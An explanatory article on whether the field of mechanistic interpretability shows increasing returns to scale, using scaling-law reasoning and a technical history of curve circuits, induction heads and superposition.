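# The growth of mechanistic interpretability as a test of increasing returns in a research field

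## What increasing returns in a research field would mean

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks, the kind of program that runs chatbots and image recognisers. In 2020 a handful of people worked on it. By 2025 it was one of the largest areas of AI safety research, which tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and it had shared software, training programmes and a place at academic conferences.

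Mechanistic interpretability may have had increasing returns, meaning that its researchers made one another more productive as their numbers grew, or it may only have grown larger. Headcount can't settle which, because a field with ten times as many people can publish far more than before even if each person gets less done than the founders did. Testing for increasing returns requires measuring output per researcher and accounting for other factors that might have changed it.

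### Output, headcount and the exponent

People who study how output changes with size, mostly in economics and in research on cities, often write the relation as

Y = A·N^β

Suppose a field's output is Y = A·N^β, where Y is total output in some period, such as a year, and N is the number of researchers. A stands for everything other than the field's size that makes research easier or harder, and β is the scaling exponent. Dividing both sides by N gives output per researcher, Y/N = A·N^(β−1). With A fixed, the field has increasing returns if β is above 1, because average output per researcher rises as the field grows. If β equals 1, output per researcher doesn't depend on the field's size, and if β is below 1, it falls as the field grows.

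In a hypothetical field, 10 people produce 10 results a year. The field then grows to 100 people while A stays the same.

| β | Total output at 100 people | Output per researcher | Output added by one more researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 63 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 158 | 1.58 | 1.90 |

Even in the top row, output has risen more than sixfold, while the average researcher's productivity has fallen by over a third. Someone who followed that field through its publications would probably call it thriving and would have no reason to suspect the fall in productivity.

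The last column is the marginal output, the slope of the curve at 100 people, which under this formula always equals β times the average. So the marginal contribution is below the average where returns diminish and above it where they increase, a rule also given in *Thinking at the margin*, an EA Concepts reference page for people choosing where to give money or time. A funder deciding whether to pay for a 101st researcher needs the marginal figure, while the average shows whether researchers as a group became more productive.

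Y is hard to measure. Papers are the easiest thing to count, but Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* that the number of papers is a poor proxy for how fast knowledge advances. Researchers could raise the number of papers per head by putting less into each one.

### When the times change along with the size

Growth in A can look like increasing returns. Suppose β is 1, so that the field's size has no effect on output per person, and A doubles while the field grows from 10 people to 100, because computing got cheaper and better models became available to study. Output rises twentyfold. An analyst who knew only headcount and output would calculate an exponent of log 20 / log 10, about 1.3, and would report increasing returns that do not exist. More generally, if headcount grows at a steady rate n and A at a steady rate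 g, the measured exponent is β + g/n. A longer record of a single field growing this way would not separate the two effects, because headcount and A rise together the whole time.

Research on cities has run into this repeatedly. Ribeiro, Meirelles and colleagues (2020), in *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities*, compared economic output with population in more than 5,500 Brazilian cities from 1998 to 2014. Across cities in any one year the exponent averaged 1.04. Followed through time, individual cities showed much steeper slopes, because output was rising everywhere whatever the population did. Once the researchers subtracted that common rise, the individual slopes scattered around the cross-city figure. (The same correction made matters worse when they tried it on the length of water pipes, so it is no cure-all.)

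The correction requires data from other cities. By analogy, testing one research field requires data from other fields, or separate evidence on how A changed. *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026) studied 19 cities in which built-up area had grown roughly in proportion to population, with an exponent near 1 for each. Comparing the same cities at a single date gave an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7, because their different histories had left them with different densities, which affected the fitted line. Comparing large and small research fields in a single year could similarly mislead about what happens to any one of them as it grows.

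A can fall as well as rise, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first and the rest take more work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the effective number of researchers worldwide grew about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while technological progress kept roughly the same pace. Some of this fall in progress per researcher may have come from using up the easy ideas, which a smaller workforce would also have done, only later. An exponent calculated from these figures without allowing for that would be very low, and possibly too low.

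A field's average productivity also depends on who joins it. Nomaler, Frenken and Heimeriks (2014), in *On Scaling of Scientific Knowledge Production in U.S. Metropolitan Areas*, found that the number of scientific papers rose much faster than population from smaller to larger cities, but warned against concluding that big cities make scientists productive. Productive scientists may move to elite institutions that happen to be in big cities. Selection can also bias the average in the opposite direction. If the most able people enter a new field first, average productivity drops as others follow, even if the growing number of researchers makes no one less productive.

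### Why size might help, and what it costs

Some work, such as writing a software library or a good tutorial, needs doing only once, however many people use it. Suppose such shared work occupies the equivalent of five researchers and everyone else produces one result a year. A field of 10 then yields 5 results, or half a result per person, while a field of 100 yields 95. Fitting the power law to those two points gives β = 1.28, even though the hundredth researcher added one result, the same as the eleventh. *Concave and convex altruism*, an essay about how the good done by a project varies with the resources put into it, gives the example of a photographer who must travel and set up the equipment before taking any pictures. The average cost per picture falls with every shot, though each extra shot costs the same. By the definition used here, a field with shared work of this kind does have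 increasing returns, but they diminish towards constant returns as the field grows. Between 100 and 1,000 people, the exponent in this example is only 1.02.

Complementarity, where one person's work makes another person's work more productive, could last longer. For example, a method for finding the part of a network behind some behaviour becomes more useful once a colleague has worked out how to interpret that part. The number of possible pairs rises much faster than the number of people, from 45 pairs among 10 researchers to 4,950 among 100. *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) builds a model on this count. If every pair in a group of N people adds a fixed amount b to the total, output per head is a + b(N−1)/2, where a is what a person achieves alone, so it keeps rising as the group grows. But nobody can work closely with 99 colleagues,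 so the model includes a breakpoint beyond which a group splits into subgroups and the gain from each new member shrinks. Kenna and Berche tested the model on the British government's 2008 assessment of university research. Among 45 applied mathematics groups, assessed quality rose with group size up to about 12 or 13 people and then nearly levelled off. Good groups may also find it easier to hire, which would produce some of the same pattern, but Kenna and Berche judged this the weaker effect. Their data cover university groups, whose members mostly work in the same place, and a worldwide field may behave differently.

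A larger field also lets people specialise and check each other's work. In a field of ten people, the same person may have to train the models, write the analysis code, work out the theory and explain the results to outsiders. A field of a hundred can support someone who does only the engineering and does it well. It can also spare people to rerun published experiments, which brings them little credit but saves others from building on mistakes.

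Specialisation can also be a sign that a field has become too hard to follow. In *Research Debt*, a 2017 essay, Chris Olah and Shan Carter observed that as a research group grows, explaining an idea takes the same effort as before, but understanding everyone else's ideas takes more with each new member. Past some size, people stop trying to follow everything and specialise in narrower areas. Olah later became a central figure in mechanistic interpretability, and much of the field's early writing reads like an attempt to keep that effort low.

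Nunn and colleagues model the burden of keeping up mathematically. Each simulated researcher has a level of knowledge, a whole number, and acts at random moments. Those at the front of the field raise their level by one, and those behind copy the best level they can see. With N researchers the front advances at a speed of about √(2N/π), so β is one half, and a tenfold larger community moves only about three times as fast. In a community of 10, roughly a quarter of all actions produce something new, but in a community of 100 only about 8 per cent do, because the other researchers are catching up. No other arrangement within this family of models does better. The model has no shared tools or division of labour, and all its knowledge lies along a single line, so it isolates one disadvantage of size and leaves out the benefits. It also leaves out unknowing duplication of work between teams, which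 *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats as the most obvious reason for diminishing returns to adding researchers at the same time.

### Critical mass and the two S-curves

Critical mass is the size above which a field keeps growing without special support, because students can find supervisors and graduates can find jobs. A smaller field loses people faster than it gains them unless a funder or founder keeps supporting it. If each of the field's N researchers brings in r(N) newcomers a year, and a fraction d of researchers leave each year, the field gains (r(N) − d)·N people a year. Critical mass is the size at which r(N) rises above d.

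That expression does not include output. A field with β = 0.8 can therefore pass critical mass if people want to join it, whether for the salaries, out of worry about AI, or because somebody wrote an inviting introductory course. Conversely, five people who make each other much more productive may scatter when their grant ends.

There is some evidence that a field can grow while its number of papers per new author falls. In *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008) fitted a model borrowed from epidemiology to six fields, treating the adoption of a research topic like the spread of an infection. In research on prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease, they estimated that each active author drew in 1.87 others on average, enough for growth to sustain itself, while new papers rose less than in proportion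 to new authors. Their model has no threshold size, so these results do not measure critical mass.

It is uncertain whether research has thresholds, despite the popularity of the phrase "critical mass". In *Scale-free growth in regional scientific capacity building explains long-term scientific dominance*, Servedio, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) traced where scientists in semiconductor, stem cell and internet research first published in a new region. They found that regions with more scientists attracted more, along a smooth curve, with no evidence of a critical mass. This result concerns regions competing within a field, so an entire field might still have a threshold. Kenna and Berche estimate a critical mass of about 6 people for an applied mathematics group and 13 for a physics group. They derive these figures from the size at which an extra post begins to add more than it would in a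 large group. They interpret that size as a threshold for survival, which is a further inference because the derivation concerns marginal output.

The S-shaped curve adds to the confusion because people draw it on two different pairs of axes. The first curve shows the number of researchers in a field over time, which often grows slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. The second shows total output against the number of researchers, and it may also be S-shaped, with increasing returns at first and diminishing returns later. Donny Feng, writing about where charitable money does most good, divides this second curve into a lag phase, a growth phase and a maturity phase. A field that is adding researchers quickly could be in any of these phases, so its growth doesn't show whether it has increasing returns.

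An additional researcher contributes most where the output curve is steepest. Beyond that point, each recruit adds less than the one before, but average output per researcher keeps rising until a recruit's contribution falls to that average. A single β for a field's whole history doesn't capture these changes and is best read as a rough average over the range of field sizes observed.

### The parts of a neural network

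Mechanistic interpretability studies neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The basic unit, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the neuron's *activation*. With that function, inputs of 4 and 1, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a constant of 0.5, the sum is 1.5 and so is the activation. If the two inputs are swapped, the sum is −3 and the activation is 0. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and the activations of one layer become the inputs of the next.

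During training, an algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring its error and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce that error. Afterwards the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Studying the weights is a bit like reading a program's compiled code, and studying the activations is like watching the computer's memory while the program runs. The activations of a layer with 500 neurons form a list of 500 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a 500-dimensional space. A network can store a piece of information along a direction in that space, spread over many neurons with none devoted to it.

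Nearly all large language models use a design called the *transformer*, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list then travels through the layers along a channel known as the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in:

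new stream = old stream + what the layer computed

Because the layers only add to the stream, its final value is the sum of what every earlier part contributed, and a researcher can ask how much each part added.

Attention heads and layers of ordinary neurons do the adding. *Attention heads* carry information from one token's stream to another's. For the current token, a head computes a short list of numbers called a query, and for that token and each earlier one it computes another list called a key. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention that token gets, and the shares add up to one. The head then mixes further lists, called values, in those proportions and adds the mixture to the current token's stream. In "the dog was tired, so it slept", a head at "it" might give most of its attention to "dog", which would bring information about the dog into the stream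 for "it". Layers of ordinary neurons then process each token's stream separately. At the end, the network converts the final stream into a score for every possible next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers in the field have often analysed, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each, and a residual stream 768 numbers wide.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what algorithm a neural network's arithmetic carries out, in terms a person can follow. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the full ambition as a specification possibly as explicit as pseudocode. Researchers also want to know which internal parts cause which behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that they therefore change values inside the network directly instead of only observing its inputs and outputs.

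A finished explanation of this sort would be the natural unit for Y, but the field has no agreed test for when an explanation is finished. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers in the field do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Since the early work on image networks, they have had two working notions, features and circuits, and for years a result usually meant finding one or the other.

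## 2014 to early 2021: features and circuits in image networks

Chris Olah started working on interretability in about 2014, first at Google Brain, a deep learning research group, and later at OpenAI. In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he recalled that "a pretty small set of people" shared the interest. He had tried describing how networks bend their data and reducing activations to fewer dimensions, but made little progress with either. He settled on working out what each neuron does and how the neurons connect, an approach he called "almost stupidly simple".

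The networks he studied classified images, as most well-known networks did then. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field's name, point out that over three times as many papers at a leading machine learning conference in 2020 cited work from the main computer vision conference as cited work from any computational linguistics conference. In computer vision, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influenced a network's answer.

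### Saliency maps under suspicion

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave a simple method for making a saliency map. An image network gives a photograph a score for each class, such as "dog". A single calculation, running backwards from one score to the image, finds the slope for each pixel, which is how fast the score changes as that pixel changes. The map shows the size of each slope. If a network only computed w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two pixels, the slopes would be the weights and would describe the network completely. In a deep network, the slopes hold only for images very close to the original. The maps still contained real information about where objects were. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in a 2013 contest and had an error rate of 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 for the winner, although they had not trained their network on object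 locations.

Later methods altered the calculation, often to get better-looking maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depended on the network. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the map each time. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that explains recognition ought to change. With guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes on the way back to the image, the map stayed the same however many layers they randomised.

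In a second test they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. The network did no better than guessing on new images, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as relevant. An edge detector, a simple filter that uses no network or training data, produced very similar pictures.

Plain slopes, the 2013 method, passed both tests, as did a method called GradCAM. Some others gave mixed results. In one example, a bird was still visible in the map after several layers had been randomized, although the signs of the underlying numbers no longer matched the originals. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reviews these experiments and counts only two methods that fully passed. The experiments discredited particular methods and the habit of judging maps by eye, but not the basic idea.

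Even an accurate saliency map doesn't show what the network computed. If it highlights a dog's ear, the network may have responded to the ear's shape, its fur or its edge against the background. Olah wanted to understand the computation. Saphra and Wiegreffe report, based on his later statements, that he coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency methods. They trace the term's public use to a series of articles that opened in March 2020 with *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI. According to that article's note on contributions, Olah first tried to understand the "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights" in 2018.

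### Feature visualisation

The weight between two neurons is hard to interpret without knowing what those neurons respond to. Researchers mainly used feature visualisation to find this out. The core idea dates from 2009, and *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) turned it into a reliable procedure.

Feature visualisation adjusts an image while keeping the network's weights fixed, the reverse of what happens in training. The researcher picks a neuron and starts with an image of random noise. A program calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the neuron's activation, makes all those changes at once, and repeats. After enough rounds, the image should contain whatever the neuron responds to most strongly.

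In this bare form the procedure fails, because it produces fine, noisy patterns that excite the neuron strongly but don't resemble anything recognizable. To reduce this problem, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5 per cent and rotated it by up to 5 degrees before every step, so that only patterns that survived these changes kept growing. They also represented the image as a sum of coarse and fine waves and adjusted those waves instead of individual pixels, scaling them so that fine detail wouldn't dominate. A typical picture took 2,560 steps.

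Everything in a picture generated to excite a neuron is there because it raised the neuron's activation, which isn't true of a photograph that happens to excite it. But a single generated picture can still mislead. One neuron's picture had eyes and downward-curving edges, like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several pictures together, with a reward for making them differ, some had no eyes, but all had fur texture. The photographs that activated the neuron included one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

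Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) combined these pictures with the older question of what influences a network's output. Its methods could show that a network had detected a floppy ear and that the ear raised the probability of "Labrador retriever". Google released the code as a library named Lucid, with notebooks that ran in a web browser with one click.

### The three claims of *Zoom In*

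*Zoom In* made three claims, which it called speculative. It compared them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

The first claim was that features are the basic units of neural networks, that they correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations, and that people can understand them. A direction is often a single neuron, but it can also be a weighted combination of several. The second claim was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. A circuit here is a piece of the network made up of some features, often fewer than a dozen, and the weights between them. The third claim, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

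The evidence for universality was thin, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between coarse and fine texture in four networks with different designs. Universality matters for returns to scale because, if it holds, an explanation worked out on one network saves effort on the next. If it mostly fails, Olah and colleagues wrote, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope these stopped changing every year.

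### The curve circuit

Most of the evidence came from InceptionV1, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into categories and has about 10,000 neurons. Each neuron acts as a small detector that the network applies at every position in the image, so the neuron's output is a grid of activations, one for each position.

Ten neurons in layer 3b respond to curves, each most strongly to a different orientation. They get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. Because position matters, the connection from one early detector to one later detector is a five-by-five grid of weights. When Olah and colleagues plotted the grid for two detectors of the same orientation, the large positive weights formed a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. For early detectors of the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve were negative.

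An example with invented numbers shows how this detects a curve. Suppose the later neuron gives the matching early detector a weight of +1 at five squares along an arc, gives the opposite detector a weight of −1 at the same squares, and adds a constant of −2. A curve in the right orientation activates the matching detector at all five squares, so the sum is 5 − 2 = 3 and the neuron fires. A straight line might activate that detector only at the one square where the line runs along the arc, so the sum is 1 − 2 = −1, which the network replaces with zero. The opposite curve gives −5 − 2 = −7, which also becomes zero. The real neurons also take input from line detectors, and from many other neurons through small weights that nobody had explained.

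In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues closely examined the later neurons, especially one called 3b:379. Feature visualisation always produced curves, even when the researchers added a reward for variety. When they rotated a photograph that excited one neuron, that neuron's activation fell and the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rose. Simple drawings of curves pushed activations as high as 24 standard deviations above average. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing 3b:379's responses, and nearly all the images that strongly excited it were curves.

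The weak responses were harder to interpret. Strong activations are rare, and curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55 per cent of the neuron's total activation. The researchers attributed much of the rest to noise and labelling mistakes, and some images that Cammarata had marked as unrelated turned out to contain faint curves. They also found that barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

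Rebuilding the circuit was a more demanding test. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes a network whose weights the researchers set themselves, without training, based on their account of how curve detection works. Its curve neurons responded much like those in InceptionV1 across a range of sizes and orientations. In a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described this as rebuilding hundreds of neurons over five layers with a small Python program. A network built from a wrong account would have been unlikely to work. The result shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to detect curves, though InceptionV1 may also do other things through the small weights the account leaves out.

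The talk also included a test on a different circuit. After the researchers removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, InceptionV1 misclassified animals that faced right. Saliency maps had been harder to check because they don't predict the effect of editing a particular weight.

This work was laborious. The team expected to spend a week on the curve neurons but spent months. Rough understanding came much faster, and Olah said in his talk that the team understood about 3,000 InceptionV1 neurons "quite well". In the 2021 interview, he said that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters, at a time when the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

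### Neurons with several meanings

Each curve neuron seemed to respond to one kind of thing, which made it easier to interpret. But InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Zoom In* called such neurons *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had shown pictures of 4e:55 in 2017 and had already suspected that neurons might be the wrong units for understanding a network.

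Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and its value doesn't show which of them matter.

A circuit for cars suggested how such neurons arise. One neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 detects cars by combining windows at the top of its field with wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that respond mainly to dogs, and has no equally clean car detector. Olah and colleagues called this arrangement superposition and thought it was a way of fitting more features into a limited number of neurons. They hoped someone would find a way to "unfold" a network into pure features, but they had no method yet.

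### What a shared vocabulary might do for productivity

One researcher's findings make another's work easier only if the findings fit together. Circuits are by definition made of features, so a feature that one researcher identifies can serve as a part in circuits that others study. For example, InceptionV1's detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature all use the curve neurons. A researcher who wants to explain a circle detector can start from the published account of curves instead of repeating what might be months of work.

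Having one network that everyone could look at also helped. OpenAI ran a public website, Microscope, with pictures for each of InceptionV1's neurons, so two people discussing neuron 4e:55 could be sure they meant the same one. Olah compared neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its instructions. His team used feature visualisations as names for the neurons because a picture of a car is easier to remember than "mixed4c:447".

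The vocabulary also let researchers divide the vague aim of understanding neural networks into small tasks, such as explaining how ten particular neurons detect curves, which gave newcomers a place to start. Distill, the online journal that published *Zoom In* and its successors, invited short papers on single circuits or small families of features, and mentioned on its project page that small projects might be available to newcomers who asked. *Image Model Interpretability*, an online list of open problems, later included the question of whether curve detectors form suddenly during training. The question needed only one line because earlier work had already established what a curve detector was.

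These are reasons to expect complementarity, but evidence for it would have to come from later work. The clearest sign would be a different team using a named feature or circuit to do something that would otherwise have been much harder. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) is a good candidate. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues had noticed gaps in the range of orientations that the 3b curve neurons covered. The 2024 paper applied sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features, and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in that range. It also separated some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. The 2020 work had already described curve detectors and given a reason to think some were missing.

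One example from four years later is weak evidence about productivity in 2020, when most of the reuse was within a single team. Five of the six people who wrote *Curve Circuits* had also written *Curve Detectors*. Reuse is also common in all kinds of research. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the 2018 randomisation test on its own saliency maps, so the older approach also produced tools that were still being reused years later. Reuse would be evidence of increasing returns only if it saved more work per researcher as the field grew.

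Researchers also never agreed on a definition of the central term, "feature". *Zoom In*'s glossary defines a feature as any function that turns the input into a single number, and has a separate entry for "meaningful" features. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a review of the field, counts only interpretable properties as features. Neuron 4e:55 is one polysemantic feature under the first definition but encodes three features under the second. Two teams could therefore agree about every neuron in a network and still report different numbers of features.

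This limited what the vocabulary could contribute, especially to attempts to measure progress by counting features. It was less of a problem for work on particular examples. People who disagreed about features in general could still test neuron 3b:379, and the account of the curve neurons was specific enough for others to extend or refute. The named examples probably contributed more to complementarity than the general definitions did.

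### How many people worked this way by 2021

Olah's 2020 talk gives the best available headcount. The project's open discussion channel had more than 300 members, about 20 of them active, and about 10 researchers at several institutions were working on circuits projects. According to *Curve Circuits*, the channel had more than 600 members by the end of January 2021. The number of researchers may not have doubled too, since joining a channel takes much less commitment than starting a project. Distill's page for the series lists nine authors.

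A reasonable estimate for early 2021 is therefore 10 to 20 people, perhaps 15. The full-time equivalent was probably lower, since some may have had other work. The estimate leaves out researchers who studied individual neurons in language models but called their work something else.

The series had nine articles, published between March 2020 and April 2021, or roughly 0.6 per person if 15 people were involved. This overstates how productive the period was, because some of the experiments on curves date from mid-2018.

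## 2021 to 2022: transformers, induction heads and superposition

By the time the series on image circuits ended in April 2021, Chris Olah had left OpenAI with colleagues who founded Anthropic. There he and a new team turned from image networks to transformers. Much of the earlier method didn't carry over, because InceptionV1 had nothing like an attention head and single neurons in language models were much harder to interpret than curve detectors.

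The team therefore began with the simplest transformers they could train. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzes models with one or two layers that contain attention heads but no ordinary neurons. GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, has 96 layers. Elhage and colleagues called the omission of neurons a major weakness, because the neuron layers hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

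### The residual stream as a shared channel

Each layer reads from the residual stream through one matrix of weights and writes to it through another. Because layers change the stream only by adding to it, a researcher can multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of any later layer to get the effective connection between them. Elhage and colleagues called these products virtual weights and treated the stream as a communication channel that all the layers share.

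An attention head usually handles only 64 or 128 numbers at a time, while the residual stream may have thousands of dimensions, so two heads can write in separate directions without interfering with each other. The stream is still crowded, because halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers have about 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream, and all of their results have to pass through it.

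The stream's individual dimensions also have no special meaning. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So it would make little sense to interpret the stream one dimension at a time, as Olah's earlier team had done with neurons.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

The weights of an attention head do two separable jobs. If x_j is the stream at token j, then the head adds this to the stream at token i:

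output_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

A_ij is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. The query and key weights determine these shares and form what Elhage and colleagues called the QK circuit. The value and output weights, W_V and W_O, form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from a token it attends to.

In a one-layer model, both circuits reduce to tables of tokens. The QK table scores every pairing of a current token with an earlier one. The OV table lists how much attending to each earlier token raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has some 2.5 billion entries, so the researchers searched for the largest ones, most of which described copying. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly raised the probability of tokens that had already appeared.

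A type of mistake was also visible in the tables. Suppose a head attends to "keep" when the current token is "in" or "at", and raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay". That helps with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but because the OV table depends only on "keep", the head also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by reading the weights. They were more cautious about claiming to understand the model fully, and compared their knowledge to that of someone who can query a huge database but can't hold its contents in mind.

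### An induction head, token by token

With a second layer, one head can use the output of a head in the first. The most important example is the *induction head*, which completes the pattern "A B … A" with "B". In the text "Mrs Potter smiled and Mrs", with each word as one token, A is "Mrs" and B is "Potter", so the head predicts "Potter" next.

| Position | Token | What a first-layer head adds to the stream | Match with a query for "Mrs" |
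|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | nothing useful | none |
| 2 | Potter | the previous token was "Mrs" | strong |
| 3 | smiled | the previous token was "Potter" | none |
| 4 | and | the previous token was "smiled" | none |
| 5 | Mrs | the previous token was "and" | none |

The first-layer head always attends to the previous token and copies it. At position 5, the induction head in the second layer forms a query from the current token, "Mrs". Its keys come from the information in the third column, so the best match is position 2, just after the earlier "Mrs". The OV circuit then copies "Potter" from there and raises its score as the next token. If the keys had come from the tokens themselves, the head would have attended to position 1 and copied "Mrs".

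Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens, repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help with such sequences, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. The weights also fitted the account, since the QK circuits favoured matching tokens and the OV circuits favoured copying. The researchers later found that a bug in their software had distorted one diagram. The corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also used the output of a head that attends to several earlier tokens, so the two-step account describes only the simplest kind of induction head.

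The number of people who did this work is unclear. The paper lists 25 authors, but according to its note on contributions, the framework came from conversations and experiments among four of them. Many of the others built the systems for training models or ran the computing cluster. In Y = A·N^β, such support raises A, so a small team with it can produce more even without increasing returns to size.

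### Induction heads and in-context learning

Language models predict later parts of a text better than earlier parts because they have more preceding text to use. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, since the model adapts to the text while its weights stay fixed. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of any size.

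They measured in-context learning as the fall in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, and tracked it through the training of 34 transformers. These included small models of one to six layers, with and without ordinary neurons, and a series of full-scale models from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In every model with at least two layers, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training. In the examples they describe most closely, the fall in error grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, their unit of error, while the model trained on its first few billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which can't form the two-step circuit, showed no abrupt improvement.

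Induction heads and in-context learning might appear together because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. In one experiment they changed the model so that each head could blend a token's key with the previous token's key. This supplies the one-token shift that otherwise requires a first-layer head. One-layer models with the change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it sooner than usual.

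They also removed attention heads from trained small models one at a time and measured the effect. In the small models without neurons, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. They had no such removals for the full-scale models. Their own grading of the evidence reflects this:

| Models | Induction heads cause some in-context learning | Induction heads cause most of it |
|---|---|---|
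| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with neurons | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

For the large models, the researchers had only about 15 snapshots from each training run, so the matching timing is weaker evidence there. They also suggested that the jump may instead be the moment when a model first learns to combine heads across layers, which would produce induction heads along with other useful mechanisms. Larger models have more heads and so more room for these mechanisms.

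A few heads in the 13-billion-parameter model suggest that the mechanism can do more than copy. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by a narrow test, copying repeated random tokens. One head that passed this test also attended to the matching words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another attended to earlier examples of the same category, such as a month followed by an animal, with about 65 per cent of its attention on correct ones. These selected examples make the broad claim plausible but don't measure how much of in-context learning the mechanism accounts for.

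The induction head gave other researchers something definite to test. By February 2023, Olah could list several reproductions of the basic results and a more rigorous study of the circuit by Chan and colleagues. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, published in 2024, examined why models form several induction heads and why these appear so suddenly. According to its abstract, "relatively little" was known about these questions.

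### A model small enough to show superposition

The layers of neurons were still hard to analyze. Olah's team suspected that the cause was superposition, the overlapping of features that *Zoom In* had proposed, but nobody had clearly demonstrated it. Nobody knows the true list of features in a real network, so researchers can't check a proposed list against it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition* by making up the features themselves.

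Each input, x, is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. The *sparsity*, S, is the probability that a feature is absent, with a value of zero. When it is present, its value is a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses the input to a shorter list of m numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to rebuild the original:

x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the total of I_i(x_i − x'_i)², where I_i is the feature's *importance*, the weight given to its error.

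Two features whose directions are at right angles don't affect each other's reconstruction. But a space of m dimensions can hold at most m directions that are all at right angles to each other, so any further feature must overlap with others. When that feature is present, the others look slightly present or slightly negative. Elhage and colleagues called this interference.

"Toy Models of Superposition" gives its simplest illustration with a model that has two dimensions to represent five features of differing importance. When every feature is always present, the trained model stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80 per cent of the time, it stores four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stores all five as a pentagon.

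The model can store two features in opposite directions because of the ReLU. If one feature is present with a value of 1, the other comes out as −1, which the ReLU turns into zero. If both are present at equal strength, they cancel out and the model loses both.

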